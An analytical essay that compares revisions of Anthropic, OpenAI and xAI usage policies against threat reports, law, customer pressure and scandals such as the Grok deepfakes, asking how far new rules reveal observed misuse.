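Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm:

- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
- conventional weapons development
- distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another

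Anthropic says those responsible for the misuse include criminals after money, companies that sell spyware, state propaganda bodies, individuals with political motives, and groups that it suspects governments of sponsoring. One group ran a network of fake dating apps to defraud their users. Others built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable or the company's Mythos-class models.

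Anthropic warns that these cases "aren’t typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel activity it has found so far. Its counts of banned accounts are therefore a better source on ordinary rule-breaking. Novel cases are also the most likely to expose a gap in the rules, whereas a common scam will usually fall under a long-standing rule. The connection between misuse and new rules should therefore look stronger in this report than it would in a random sample of violations.

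Anthropic describes the period its report covers as "the past eight months" in the introduction and "the past six months" in the section on cyber operations, but gives the dates as December 2025 to August 2026 in both places. That period could be as long as nine months, and the calculations below use nine.

### From misuse to rule

Anthropic has linked four sets of rules to misuse that it describes in a threat report. The table's last column gives the earliest listed policy version that already prohibited the same basic conduct.

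| Linked rules | Misuse stopped | Report dated | Rule published | Rule effective | Basic conduct already banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer intrusion | By March 2025 | March 2025 | 15 August 2025 | 15 September 2025 | September 2023 |
| Deceptive campaigns | December 2025 to August 2026 | September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 | September 2023 |
| Weapons | December 2025 to August 2026 | September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 | September 2023 |
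| Surveillance | December 2025 to August 2026 | September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 12 November 2026 | September 2023 |

For computer intrusion, Anthropic published the rule about five months after the date of the report, and the rule took effect 31 days after publication. In 2026 Anthropic moved faster, publishing its new rules between 8 and 37 days after the report, depending on which day in September one counts from. Those rules took effect 35 days after publication.

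The delay between the misuse and the rule is harder to measure. If Anthropic stopped an operation on 31 August 2026, it published the related rule 38 days later. If it stopped one on 1 December 2025, the delay was 311 days. With the notice period included, the rule took effect between 73 and 346 days after Anthropic stopped the operation. The operations must have begun before Anthropic stopped them, so the delay from the start of the misuse was longer.

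Anthropic probably prepared its 2026 report and the new policy at the same time, drawing on the same investigations, rather than writing the policy in response to the report. The policy came out only a few weeks after the report. Rijo notes that its PDF version runs to 17 pages, and a company would struggle to draft, review and approve such a document in that time.

The last column weakens the inference most. Anthropic had banned the basic conduct in all four areas more than two years before the first month that the September 2026 report covers. In each case the rule came before the misuse, which is the reverse of the order the inference requires, and a more detailed version of the rule followed the misuse.

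### How much of the 2026 text was new

In 2026, Anthropic gathered its rules against deceptive campaigns into a section called "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". The company says it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It says its policy already prohibited this, in rules scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

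The June 2024 text supports this. Anthropic put fake reviews under fraud, pretending to be human under privacy, fake personas under misinformation, and campaigns to discredit people with false information under elections. In 2023, it had kept most of this together under "Deceptive or misleading content". So Anthropic split up its rules on deception in 2024 and reunited them in 2026. The phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" was in the 2023 text, is missing from the June 2024 text, and is in the current one. Someone who compared only the 2024 and 2026 texts would think the phrase was new and might date the first fake accounts on Claude to 2026, although Anthropic's ban dates from 2023.

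Some lines in the new section go further. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* bars users from planting misleading content in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for answers, and its example is a network of sites that pose as unaffiliated. Rijo treats this as a new prohibition. It fits the fabricated news sites that Anthropic had reported a month earlier, and it is specific enough that a careful reader could have guessed at something like them. Anthropic also forbids selling such campaigns as a service, which fits the commercial firms it had found. Neither line is in the 2023 or June 2024 text.

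The weapons rules give the closest match between a case and a clause, and a reader who inferred the misuse from the wording alone would have been right. IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by The Verge, says that Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons. The new policy bans software and components for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement".

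Even so, Anthropic did not need the new clause to stop those users. The earlier text, partly preserved in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), already prohibited the design of "weaponization and delivery processes", which would plausibly cover guidance software. This older, broader ban is easy to forget when looking only at what changed. The machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* states that the policy "now explicitly prohibits weapons development". Anthropic had prohibited it since at least September 2023, so anyone who relied on the summary would have dated the first concern about weapons three years too late.

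Surveillance falls between these two. Since 2023, Anthropic has forbidden tracking people without their consent. The 2026 text clarifies that this includes analyzing data collected earlier, and it also bans building or improving tools for such tracking. IT之家 lists the rule on tools among the changes, and the rule is consistent with a report that includes spyware vendors and systems for watching dissidents. The rule about old data could have come from the same cases, or from a customer who asked whether searching stored chat logs counted as tracking.

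Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, sorts the revision's changes into nine areas. In its announcement, Anthropic connects only three of them, deception, weapons and surveillance, with the misuse in its report. The others include new controls for hardware that could injure people. When Claude operates such equipment without human approval, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, a requirement that resembles an ordinary machine safety rule. Anthropic presents these controls as a response to Claude's growing ability to act on its own.

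Another new rule prohibits "sustained and needless" cruelty towards Anthropic's models. *Anthropic Says You Can't Be Cruel to Claude Anymore* (Tech Times UK, 2026) traces the rule to the company's work on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. Claude had been able to end persistently abusive conversations since August 2025, about fourteen months before Anthropic published the rule. The company presumably knew of such conversations when it built that feature. If so, the behaviour came before the rule, and a reader who used the policy to date it would be more than a year late.

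Cornelißen reports Anthropic's assurance that most of the revision clarifies rules it was already enforcing, and adds that a customer or legal department can now explicitly hold a team to them. That is a practical reason to write down existing rules. A new line in the policy can therefore appear without any change in what users do or how Anthropic responds.

### A yearly revision

Anthropic says it updates the policy every year in response to its models' capabilities and customer feedback. The effective dates roughly fit that schedule. The first two are nearly nine months apart, and the later intervals, excluding the quick revision of June 2024, are nearly fifteen and fourteen months.

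On a schedule like this, the date of a new rule depends mostly on when the next revision is due. Anthropic can add a rule within weeks if it discovers the misuse while drafting a revision, but the rule may wait more than a year if the discovery comes just after one. In November 2025 the company described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out largely autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026 it had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated. It published no new version of the policy between those dates, and when it published one in October, it did not include cyber operations among the new patterns of misuse behind the changes.

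The links could hold even if Anthropic revised its policy every October, because it could still choose what to change based on the past year's cases, as it says it did. In the June 2024 text, it described such a process, promising updates as it learned about "unanticipated risks from our users". But with a regular schedule, the date of a revision is only weak evidence of what prompted it. A cluster of new rules in one month may reflect a year of unrelated discoveries, and a year without new rules is no evidence that Anthropic discovered nothing.

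### Rules that Anthropic loosened or removed

Although new rules sometimes follow misuse, Anthropic's record gives little reason to read a deleted rule as a sign that the misuse has stopped. In 2023 Anthropic forbade users to "gamble or bet on sports", and by June 2024 it had removed that line. The removal doesn't suggest that users had lost interest in betting.

Anthropic relaxed some rules in stages. In 2023 businesses could not use Claude for automated decisions about loans, jobs or housing. From June 2024 they could use it in these fields if a qualified professional reviewed the result and the business disclosed its use of AI. Under the current policy, some decisions that are wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, no longer need the review. The obvious explanation is that customers wanted to build such products, and Anthropic cites their feedback as a reason for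 its updates. In June 2024 Anthropic also reserved the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers, much as OpenAI does with particular partners.

The rules on politics have changed the most. Anthropic extended its campaigning ban to everyone in 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a ban on uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. In 2026 it dropped the ban on targeting voters. Rijo found that the policy no longer contains the 2025 line prohibiting "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". A campaign may now use Claude to tailor honest messages to particular voters, but still may not use it to lie to them about how to vote or intimidate them out of voting.

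Anthropic lifted the blanket ban for a reason that has little to do with misuse. InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026) reports that the company wanted to allow legitimate civic projects, such as translating voting instructions into other languages. Adapting instructions to each voter's language is a form of personalisation, so a broad rule against personalised targeting could prohibit it along with manipulative campaigns.

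Election abuse also appears to have been rare, at least in the consumer app, according to the company's own figures. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published six days after the new policy, reports the company's analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent of conversations contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If the second figure refers to the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations, which is too few to say much about any one kind of violation. One organised operation could also do more harm than thousands of isolated requests. The figures are consistent with a rule that hindered more legitimate users than abusers, but Anthropic does not say that they led it to change the rule.

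Anthropic's rule on journalism is the clearest example of a company deleting a rule while the misuse continued. From June 2024, Anthropic classed the automatic generation and publication of media content as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure. In 2026 it took this off the high-risk list, though in the same revision it responded to fabricated news sites built with Claude. Anthropic had changed its approach, and now regulates a news site according to whether the site deceives its readers. It also states that its rules do not categorically exclude any industry.

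## Why else do companies change these rules?

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which announced the September 2025 revision, gives four reasons for the changes: user feedback, product changes, regulatory developments and enforcement priorities. Only the last is likely to involve misuse, and it might just mean making the rules easier to apply. A company might also add a rule because of competition or a lawsuit, or copy one from another company. The more easily a reason other than misuse explains a rule's wording, the weaker the rule is as evidence of misuse.

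### Clauses from European law

Law is the easiest of these causes to check, because the legal text is public. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, has banned eight uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Four days before the bans took effect, OpenAI logged a clarification of "prohibitions under applicable laws". OpenAI's October 2025 policy has a counterpart to each of the eight bans, and five of these are close enough to compare line by line.

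| Subject | Article 5 | OpenAI's rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face databases | No building or expanding them by untargeted scraping from the internet or CCTV | None without "data subject consent" | OpenAI's test is consent, whatever the source of the images |
| Live biometric identification | None in public spaces for law enforcement, with three exceptions | None in public spaces | OpenAI's rule covers every purpose and has no exceptions |
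| Social scoring | No scoring of people over time that leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | No classifying of people by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data | OpenAI's rule applies even if no bad treatment follows |
| Emotion inference | None in workplaces or education, except for medical or safety reasons | The same places and the same exception | Almost none |
| Crime prediction | None based solely on profiling or personality | None based solely on profiling or personal traits | OpenAI omits an exception for supporting human assessments that rest on facts |

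The row on emotions is the strongest evidence that the rules came from European law, because a company writing this rule after watching its own users would be unlikely to choose the same two settings and the same two exceptions as the European legislators. The term "data subject" also comes from European data protection law. OpenAI mostly made the bans shorter and stricter, which is a sensible way to turn a long statute into a list that ordinary users can follow.

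OpenAI confirms the connection in a help page, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements*. The page lists the eight bans, tells users not to use OpenAI's services for any of them, and refers to its usage policies for further explanation. The Act could therefore account for the clause on face databases even if nobody had ever tried to build one with ChatGPT, so the clause is almost no evidence that anyone has.

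The timing and the reference to "applicable laws" make January 2025 the most likely date for these clauses. The match doesn't prove that OpenAI added all of them then, because the October text came nine months after the changelog entry and OpenAI could have added some in another revision.

Anthropic has drawn on the same article for other rules besides its 2024 biometric rule. Its current policy forbids subliminal and manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions, as well as exploiting people because of their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". Its rule on inferring emotions goes further than the Act's because it isn't limited to workplaces and schools.

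American state law may explain a rule that looked more like a response to misuse. In 2026 OpenAI added a sentence forbidding users to state or imply that an AI holds professional credentials. The law firm Baker Donelson says in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that California's Assembly Bill 489 prohibits AI developers and deployers from using terms that falsely suggest a health-care licence. That law took effect on 1 January 2026, between the last two versions of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's sentence covers every profession, so it isn't copied from the law, but the law gave a lawyer updating the policy that year a good reason to add it, even if there had been no case of a fake AI doctor on ChatGPT.

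### Military and police customers

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. It then replaced this with a general rule against harming people, which kept weapons as an example but dropped "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the deletion two days later.

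OpenAI first said it made the change to improve readability. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, now that everyday users could build their own GPTs. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix said the update was partly meant to give it "the ability to have these discussions". This second reason fits the deletion much better than readability does, since three words on warfare did little to make the old policy difficult to read. OpenAI's changelog includes only the explanation about clarity.

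Critics thought OpenAI was weakening its position on military work. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had warned about the risk of military use in a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new wording emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. Much of warfare is lawful, so such a rule permits a lot of military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, thought the narrower focus on weapons left room to support military operations as long as the tool itself wasn't a weapon. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the new language vague. Felix had declined to say whether the general rule against harm covered all military use, which supports her complaint.

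The Intercept also found custom GPTs that suggested US military staff were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. If they were doing so before 10 January, they were probably breaking the old rule, and OpenAI's revision allowed what they were doing. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew about this use. But forbidden use can lead a company to drop a rule as well as add one, particularly if the people breaking it would make good customers.

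OpenAI later agreed to a Pentagon contract that covers much more than paperwork. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on 28 February, describes terms for classified systems that allow "all lawful purposes", subject to limits. OpenAI's three red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. By 2 March, it had added contract language against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with commercially purchased data. It also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. OpenAI had revised the rules for one very large customer within days, and its public changelog lists neither the agreement nor the revision.

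In November 2026, OpenAI revised its public usage policy to require its approval for law enforcement uses. The 2025 version already required approval for national security and intelligence uses. OpenAI says in its summary of the revision that it was incorporating "existing national security principles", but someone who saw only the added words might suspect that police forces had misused ChatGPT.

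OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* is more about what the company will support than about misuse it has caught. OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law or oversight. It doesn't categorically exclude offensive military operations or help with targeting. It attributes its changed approach to AI capabilities, safeguards and "the global threat environment". These reasons could all apply even if no customer had abused the service. The 2026 approval rule lets OpenAI accept sensitive customers one at a time. Because OpenAI banned military use outright in 2023, the rule is closer to a licensing system than to a new prohibition, even though it appears in a list of things users may not do.

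Pressure from a customer doesn't always change a policy. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI reached its agreement, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic had refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept its rules, so its policy versions show no trace of the dispute.

Ordinary business customers also influence the rules, with much less publicity. Anthropic requires safeguards such as human review for high-risk uses. In 2025, it limited these requirements to cases where consumers see the model's output, explaining that more companies were using Claude in dealings with other businesses.

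### Training rival models

OpenAI's longest new section in 2026 is about training other AI models. OpenAI forbids people to use its models or their outputs to produce training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" its own. The ban covers training data, tasks, scoring guides, and feedback such as labels, rankings and corrections. It also covers people who do this work for someone else, even if they never train a model themselves. OpenAI still allows research, benchmarking and ordinary product development within these limits.

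OpenAI justifies the section on safety grounds, arguing that capable models need safeguards in proportion to their risks and that training on its outputs can pass on the capabilities without the safeguards. This is plausible, since a model can learn to write working code from another model's answers without the other company's monitoring or account bans carrying over.

However, the rule's scope fits a competitive motive better than a safety one. The clause bars a rival with excellent safeguards from training on OpenAI's outputs without permission, but it doesn't bar someone from using them to build a specialised model that isn't a substitute for OpenAI's. If OpenAI were concerned only about missing safeguards, it would have based the rule on what the new model could do and how its developer protected it.

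Yet competitors do copy models in this way, so the rule may also respond to observed misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report lists such copying, which it calls distillation, as an area of misuse. Anthropic's ban is broader than OpenAI's because it covers training any AI model without authorisation. Anthropic's finding of distillation on its service doesn't show that OpenAI found it too, but a company with equally valuable models would be an obvious target.

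The detail in OpenAI's section also makes some experience with violations plausible. A lawyer working only from general principles might have written one sentence against training competing models, but OpenAI also covers contractors, data filtering, and outputs that someone collects during an evaluation and later reuses for training. It prohibits attempts to extract "protected reasoning", the working a model produces before its answer, which the company keeps from users. These additions look like attempts to close loopholes, though OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone had used them.

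Competition and misuse are hard to separate here because training a competing model counts as misuse under OpenAI's contract. Fraud would harm people even if OpenAI had no policy, but training a competing model may harm nobody except OpenAI. A threat report on distillation can therefore describe accurately what users did and still serve the company's commercial interests. The date of the rule also doesn't reliably show when the practice began. OpenAI's help article says the company was clarifying existing restrictions, which must have been elsewhere in its terms, since its 2025 usage policy has no such section.

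The new approval requirement for services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models is similarly ambiguous. A reseller can hide who made a request, which makes abusers harder to ban. It can also undercut OpenAI's prices or serve a competitor. OpenAI gives no reason for the requirement in its summary.

### Self-harm, minors and the courts

There is little evidence that lawsuits or bad press explain the rules that protect vulnerable users. OpenAI prohibited self-harm content in November 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT, so later lawsuits can't explain the basic rule. The more detailed clauses in the October 2025 text, such as those on eating disorders and dangerous challenges, could be responses to complaints. But OpenAI doesn't mention any complaint or lawsuit in its changelog entry for that revision or in its summary of the 2026 changes to the rules on minors.

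Baker Donelson comes closest to drawing the connection. The firm lists the clause on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating among the October 2025 prohibitions, and writes that lawsuits over chatbots used for companionship or therapy "continue to spur legislation". That claim is about legislatures, not OpenAI, but it suggests that lawsuits could change policies indirectly, by leading to laws that cause companies to rewrite them. Illinois, for instance, now forbids therapy by AI unless a licensed professional delivers the service. A rule added to a policy this way could come from harm on a different company's chatbot, and could appear long after that harm occurred.

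Like Bloomberg Government, the firm reads the rule on professional advice as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability, which a company can want to do before anyone has sued it. The firm notes that users can still ask for such advice.

The companies' silence isn't strong evidence against a connection, since a company facing a lawsuit over a teenager's death would have good reason not to announce that it had changed a rule in response. Lawsuits may well have influenced these clauses, but for now this is a guess based on timing and subject matter, the same kind as inferring misuse from a rule.

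### New products and tidier wording

Anthropic did not cite misuse as a reason for revising its usage policy in June 2024. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* describes the changes alongside an iPhone app, a plan for teams and the company's launch in the European Union. Anthropic says it restructured the policy, separated out high-risk uses, and began requiring organisations to tell their users that they were dealing with an AI. A company that starts selling to new kinds of customers has to specify which rules apply to whom, and much of this revision did that.

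The clearest example of a company rewriting its rules for clarity is Anthropic's 2025 revision of its rules on law enforcement. The old version had several exceptions for back-office and analytical tools, which Anthropic says sometimes made it hard to tell what was allowed. Anthropic stated that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". A reader who compared the two versions without seeing the announcement would find heavy changes to a section on police surveillance, and could easily look for a scandal behind them.

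Such assurances need checking against the text, since OpenAI also described its January 2024 revision as making the policy clearer. Even a small rewording can matter. Rijo points out that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it "learn[ed]" of a violation, but since November 2026 it may act if it suspects one. The new wording bans nothing new, but it lets Anthropic restrict an account on less evidence. Automated monitoring produces suspicions more often than proof, so the change probably reflects how Anthropic enforces its rules more than any new kind of abuse.

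Reorganisation also distorts simple counts. By Rijo's count, Anthropic's universal prohibitions grew from 14 sections to 15 in 2026, but the new section, on deceptive campaigns, mostly gathers older rules. Anthropic also replaced seven broad categories of high-risk use with eleven narrower ones and added six for physical equipment. Measuring risk by the number of headings would show a sharp increase, but most of it comes from dividing categories more finely and covering a new use for the product.

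### Similar rules at different companies

Companies can copy a rule from a competitor without having seen the misuse themselves. Baker Donelson writes that OpenAI's October 2025 rule on professional advice "mirrors similar policy revisions by Anthropic" from that August. If OpenAI did copy the rule, it would at most be evidence of Anthropic's concerns.

The dates don't support the idea that OpenAI copied Anthropic. OpenAI had prohibited tailored legal and financial advice without review by a qualified person since February 2023, seven months before Anthropic's oldest listed policy took effect. Anthropic already required human review for such advice before August 2025, when it announced that it was narrowing the situations in which the requirement applied. The firm probably mistook a long-standing similarity between the two companies' rules for a recent response.

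Policies can also resemble each other because they draw on a shared source. OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules on emotion inference with a medical and safety exception, which Article 5 of the EU AI Act explains even if neither company read the other's policy. Both also now use the word "sextortion" in their rules on children, but the term is common in child protection, so it doesn't show copying either.

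Imitation has not made the policies uniform. Davidson and colleagues found "substantial variation in the stringency and specificity" of restrictions among the five providers they compared. Companies could still have copied individual clauses from each other. Convincing evidence of this would need to include an unusual phrase that one company used first, that another adopted soon afterwards, and that has no source in the law or common usage. None of the rules compared here contains such a phrase.

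### How often companies cite misuse

The table sorts OpenAI's fourteen changelog entries and Anthropic's four revisions by the reason the company stated. OpenAI's reasons come only from the changelog's wording. Anthropic has no comparable list, so its reasons come from its announcements. The dates are OpenAI's changelog dates and Anthropic's effective dates.

| Stated reason | OpenAI | Anthropic |
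|---|---|---|
| Clearer or reorganised rules | 26 February 2021; 19 January, 9 March and 7 June 2022; 15 February 2023; 10 January 2024; 29 October 2025; 21 October 2026 | 6 June 2024 |
| Changes to application review or monitoring | 12 March 2021; 25 October and 9 November 2022 | None |
| New product or capability | 4 August 2021 | None |
| Law | 29 January 2025 | None |
| Several reasons, including observed misuse | None | 15 September 2025; 12 November 2026 |
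| No known reason | 15 November 2021 | 26 June 2024 |

Two of Anthropic's four revisions cite observed misuse, but none of OpenAI's fourteen entries do. The combined share is two of eighteen, or about 11 percent. This mostly reflects OpenAI's larger number of entries, many of which concern a review process that no longer exists. Among revisions since ChatGPT's release, the share is two of nine, or 22 percent.

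Several of these classifications are judgements. In its August 2021 entry, OpenAI wrote only that it had added information on code generation, which is treated here as a product change because Codex was released that month. The March 2021 entry mentions "case-by-case requirements" and could equally go under clearer rules. The October 2026 entry covers at least four subjects and is classified by the word OpenAI uses most in it, "clarify". Anthropic's June 2024 revision could count as a product change because the company announced it together with new products. None of these choices affects the share of revisions that cite misuse.

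The share of revisions that cite observed misuse depends on how one classifies Anthropic's 2025 revision, because its announcement mixed observed with anticipated misuse. If that revision doesn't count, only the 2026 revision remains, and the share falls to one of eighteen, or about 6 percent.

Counting whole revisions also overstates the role of misuse, because a single revision can include changes made for other reasons. Anthropic's 2025 announcement describes specific changes under four headings, and only the one on cybersecurity and agents refers to a threat report. The other three concern political content, law enforcement wording and consumer-facing uses. In 2026, Anthropic presented most of its updates as clarifications of existing rules.

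Companies don't always state their reasons, though, so 11 percent isn't an estimate of how often misuse causes a revision. In March 2022, OpenAI said it had sometimes encountered misuse before it had a clear policy on it, but its changelog doesn't show this. The stated reason for the January 2024 entry was to make the rules clearer, but customers are the better explanation given Felix's emails. If OpenAI could leave an important customer out of that entry, it could also have left misuse out of others.

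## Which known misuse left no mark on the rules?

OpenAI logged no policy revision between 29 October 2025 and 21 October 2026. In that time it published at least three threat reports describing ten operations it had found and stopped. Each operation broke the usage policy, and OpenAI wrote no new rule for any of them.

### A year of threat reports without a revision

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten cases, including a job scam from Cambodia, spam comments apparently from the Philippines, and influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. By that October, OpenAI was increasingly catching people who seemed to use several AI models at once. OpenAI has revised its usage policy three times since the reports began, but its changelog doesn't mention any of these operations.

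The first report in the gap is OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published on 25 February with seven case studies: two scams, one attempt to gather information on Americans, and four covert influence operations. In one scam, people probably based in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency that likely defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. In the other, scammers posed as law firms and offered to recover fraud victims' money. The largest influence operation came to light because a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement used the model to edit status reports on it. The operation had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

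OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. The other produced comments and cartoons against US tariffs. Hardly anyone engaged with either group.

The Russian campaign described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published on 25 August 2026, was more elaborate. Its operators used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. The posts got few views, though the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The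 website was registered in February 2025, so the campaign may have run for up to eighteen months before OpenAI exposed it.

None of this is visible in the rules. In its October 2025 text, OpenAI prohibited "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and, on the next line, election interference. Both lines are unchanged in the version that took effect a year later. ConductAtlas, which started capturing the policy on 11 May 2026, found no change to the rules up to late July. OpenAI revised the policy eight weeks after the report on the Russian campaign, but its summary of the changes included nothing about scams or influence operations.

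Two of the 2026 changes probably weren't responses to these cases, though they look like it. OpenAI now forbids users to imply that an AI holds professional credentials, and the fake law firms had used ChatGPT to make a bogus New York bar membership card. But those scammers were pretending to be human lawyers, which the rule on impersonation already covered. OpenAI also began to require approval for law enforcement uses, a few months after it banned the user linked to Chinese law enforcement. But that user wasn't allowed to use ChatGPT anyway, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China.

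The longest new section in the 2026 policy is about training rival models, which none of the ten operations involved. Someone who tried to reconstruct OpenAI's year from the policy would have missed everything in the three reports and guessed at a problem that isn't in them.

Anthropic's existing rules also covered the influence operations it had caught, but it still wrote a new section on deceptive campaigns. The two companies differ here in how they draft their rules, so the lack of a similar change in OpenAI's rules is not evidence that it saw less of this misuse than Anthropic did.

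### Sexualised images made with Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did change its rules after a scandal, but it took months. Its chatbot Grok is available as a separate app and inside the social network X, where users can tag the @Grok account and get a public reply. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). (PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.)

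On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button that let people on X edit any image there, including other users' photographs. Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualised deepfakes, or realistic fake images, of real women and children. xAI and X told the Commissioner that they became aware of this on 28 December, and news organisations were reporting it by the end of the month. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them showing children. The Commissioner didn't endorse any particular figure.

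xAI's January 2025 policy, which was in force at the time, prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", the sexualisation or exploitation of children, and violations of privacy. Bloomberg's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) pointed out on 2 January that the images of minors apparently broke this policy. It was less clear whether the images of adults did, because many of them put women in bikinis, and a user could argue that a bikini isn't pornographic.

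xAI responded with filters and product limits. On 8 January it blocked the @Grok account from making sexualised images of identifiable people and restricted the account's image generation to paying subscribers. According to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), people could still generate pictures in the separate app without paying. xAI extended the block to all versions of Grok on 14 January. In its public announcement, quoted in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), the company specifically mentioned "revealing clothing such as bikinis", which its policy did not.

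These measures probably did more than any rule could have. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed over 20,000 Grok images from the week around New Year and found that more than half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen to close to 10 percent. The old wording was apparently still in force, because xAI cited it to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, whose investigation began on 15 January.

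In a policy that took effect on 14 August 2026 under its new name, SpaceXSI, xAI prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any other alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context. The new wording settles the question about bikinis and matches the scandal very closely.

xAI probably wrote the clause between April and July 2026. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), effective 10 April, lists prohibited uses under nearly the same headings as the August policy but has no clause on undressing people. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) found the clause in a copy captured on 12 July, a month before the effective date, so xAI published it no later than 196 days after it learned of the misuse. ConductAtlas' *User Agreement to AUP Compliance* (2026) gives 11 May as the date the policy was "last updated", but ConductAtlas also took its first snapshot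 of OpenAI's policy that day, so it may only be the day tracking began.

By then regulators in Canada, Britain and the European Union were investigating, and a class action was under way in California. xAI may have written the clause for regulators and the court as much as for its users. Between the January 2025 and August 2026 texts, it also added bans on animal cruelty and forged documents, neither of which followed a comparable scandal. All three prohibitions have the same form, so a reader who hadn't followed the news couldn't tell which one xAI added in response to a scandal involving millions of images.

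A reader could also easily have watched the wrong document. The Commissioner found that the problem arose mainly through the @Grok account on X, and xAI states in its terms that X's terms, not its own, govern the use of Grok there. X did change one of its rule pages during the scandal. In *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*, a note for Open Terms Archive, Duong (2026) records new text dated 27 January on how X's automated systems protect children. The text appeared only in the British version and included links for complaints under Britain's Online Safety Act, so X was at least partly responding to the law. It concerned enforcement and added no new prohibition.

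X also revised its internal policies and issued stricter guidelines to its safety staff on 16 and 22 January, but gave the Commissioner no details. So X did rewrite its rules within four weeks of learning about the images, but in documents that no public archive holds.

The case is also hard to classify as either observed or anticipated misuse. Before the scandal, xAI had recognised in a privacy assessment that people could use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk because of its safeguards. xAI had anticipated this kind of misuse, but not that so many people would take part.

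### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. On 21 February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned an account of hers in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI later explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After an automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether it violated the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the account's use had raised alarm about possible violent intentions. OpenAI didn't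 specify what the user had asked for.

OpenAI didn't need a new rule for this case because its reviewers could ban the account under an existing one. OpenAI described its next revision, in October 2025, as creating one set of rules for all its products, though someone who learned of the ban later might connect the two because the revision came four months after it. The current policy forbids "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence", and OpenAI's summary of the 2026 changes doesn't mention violence.

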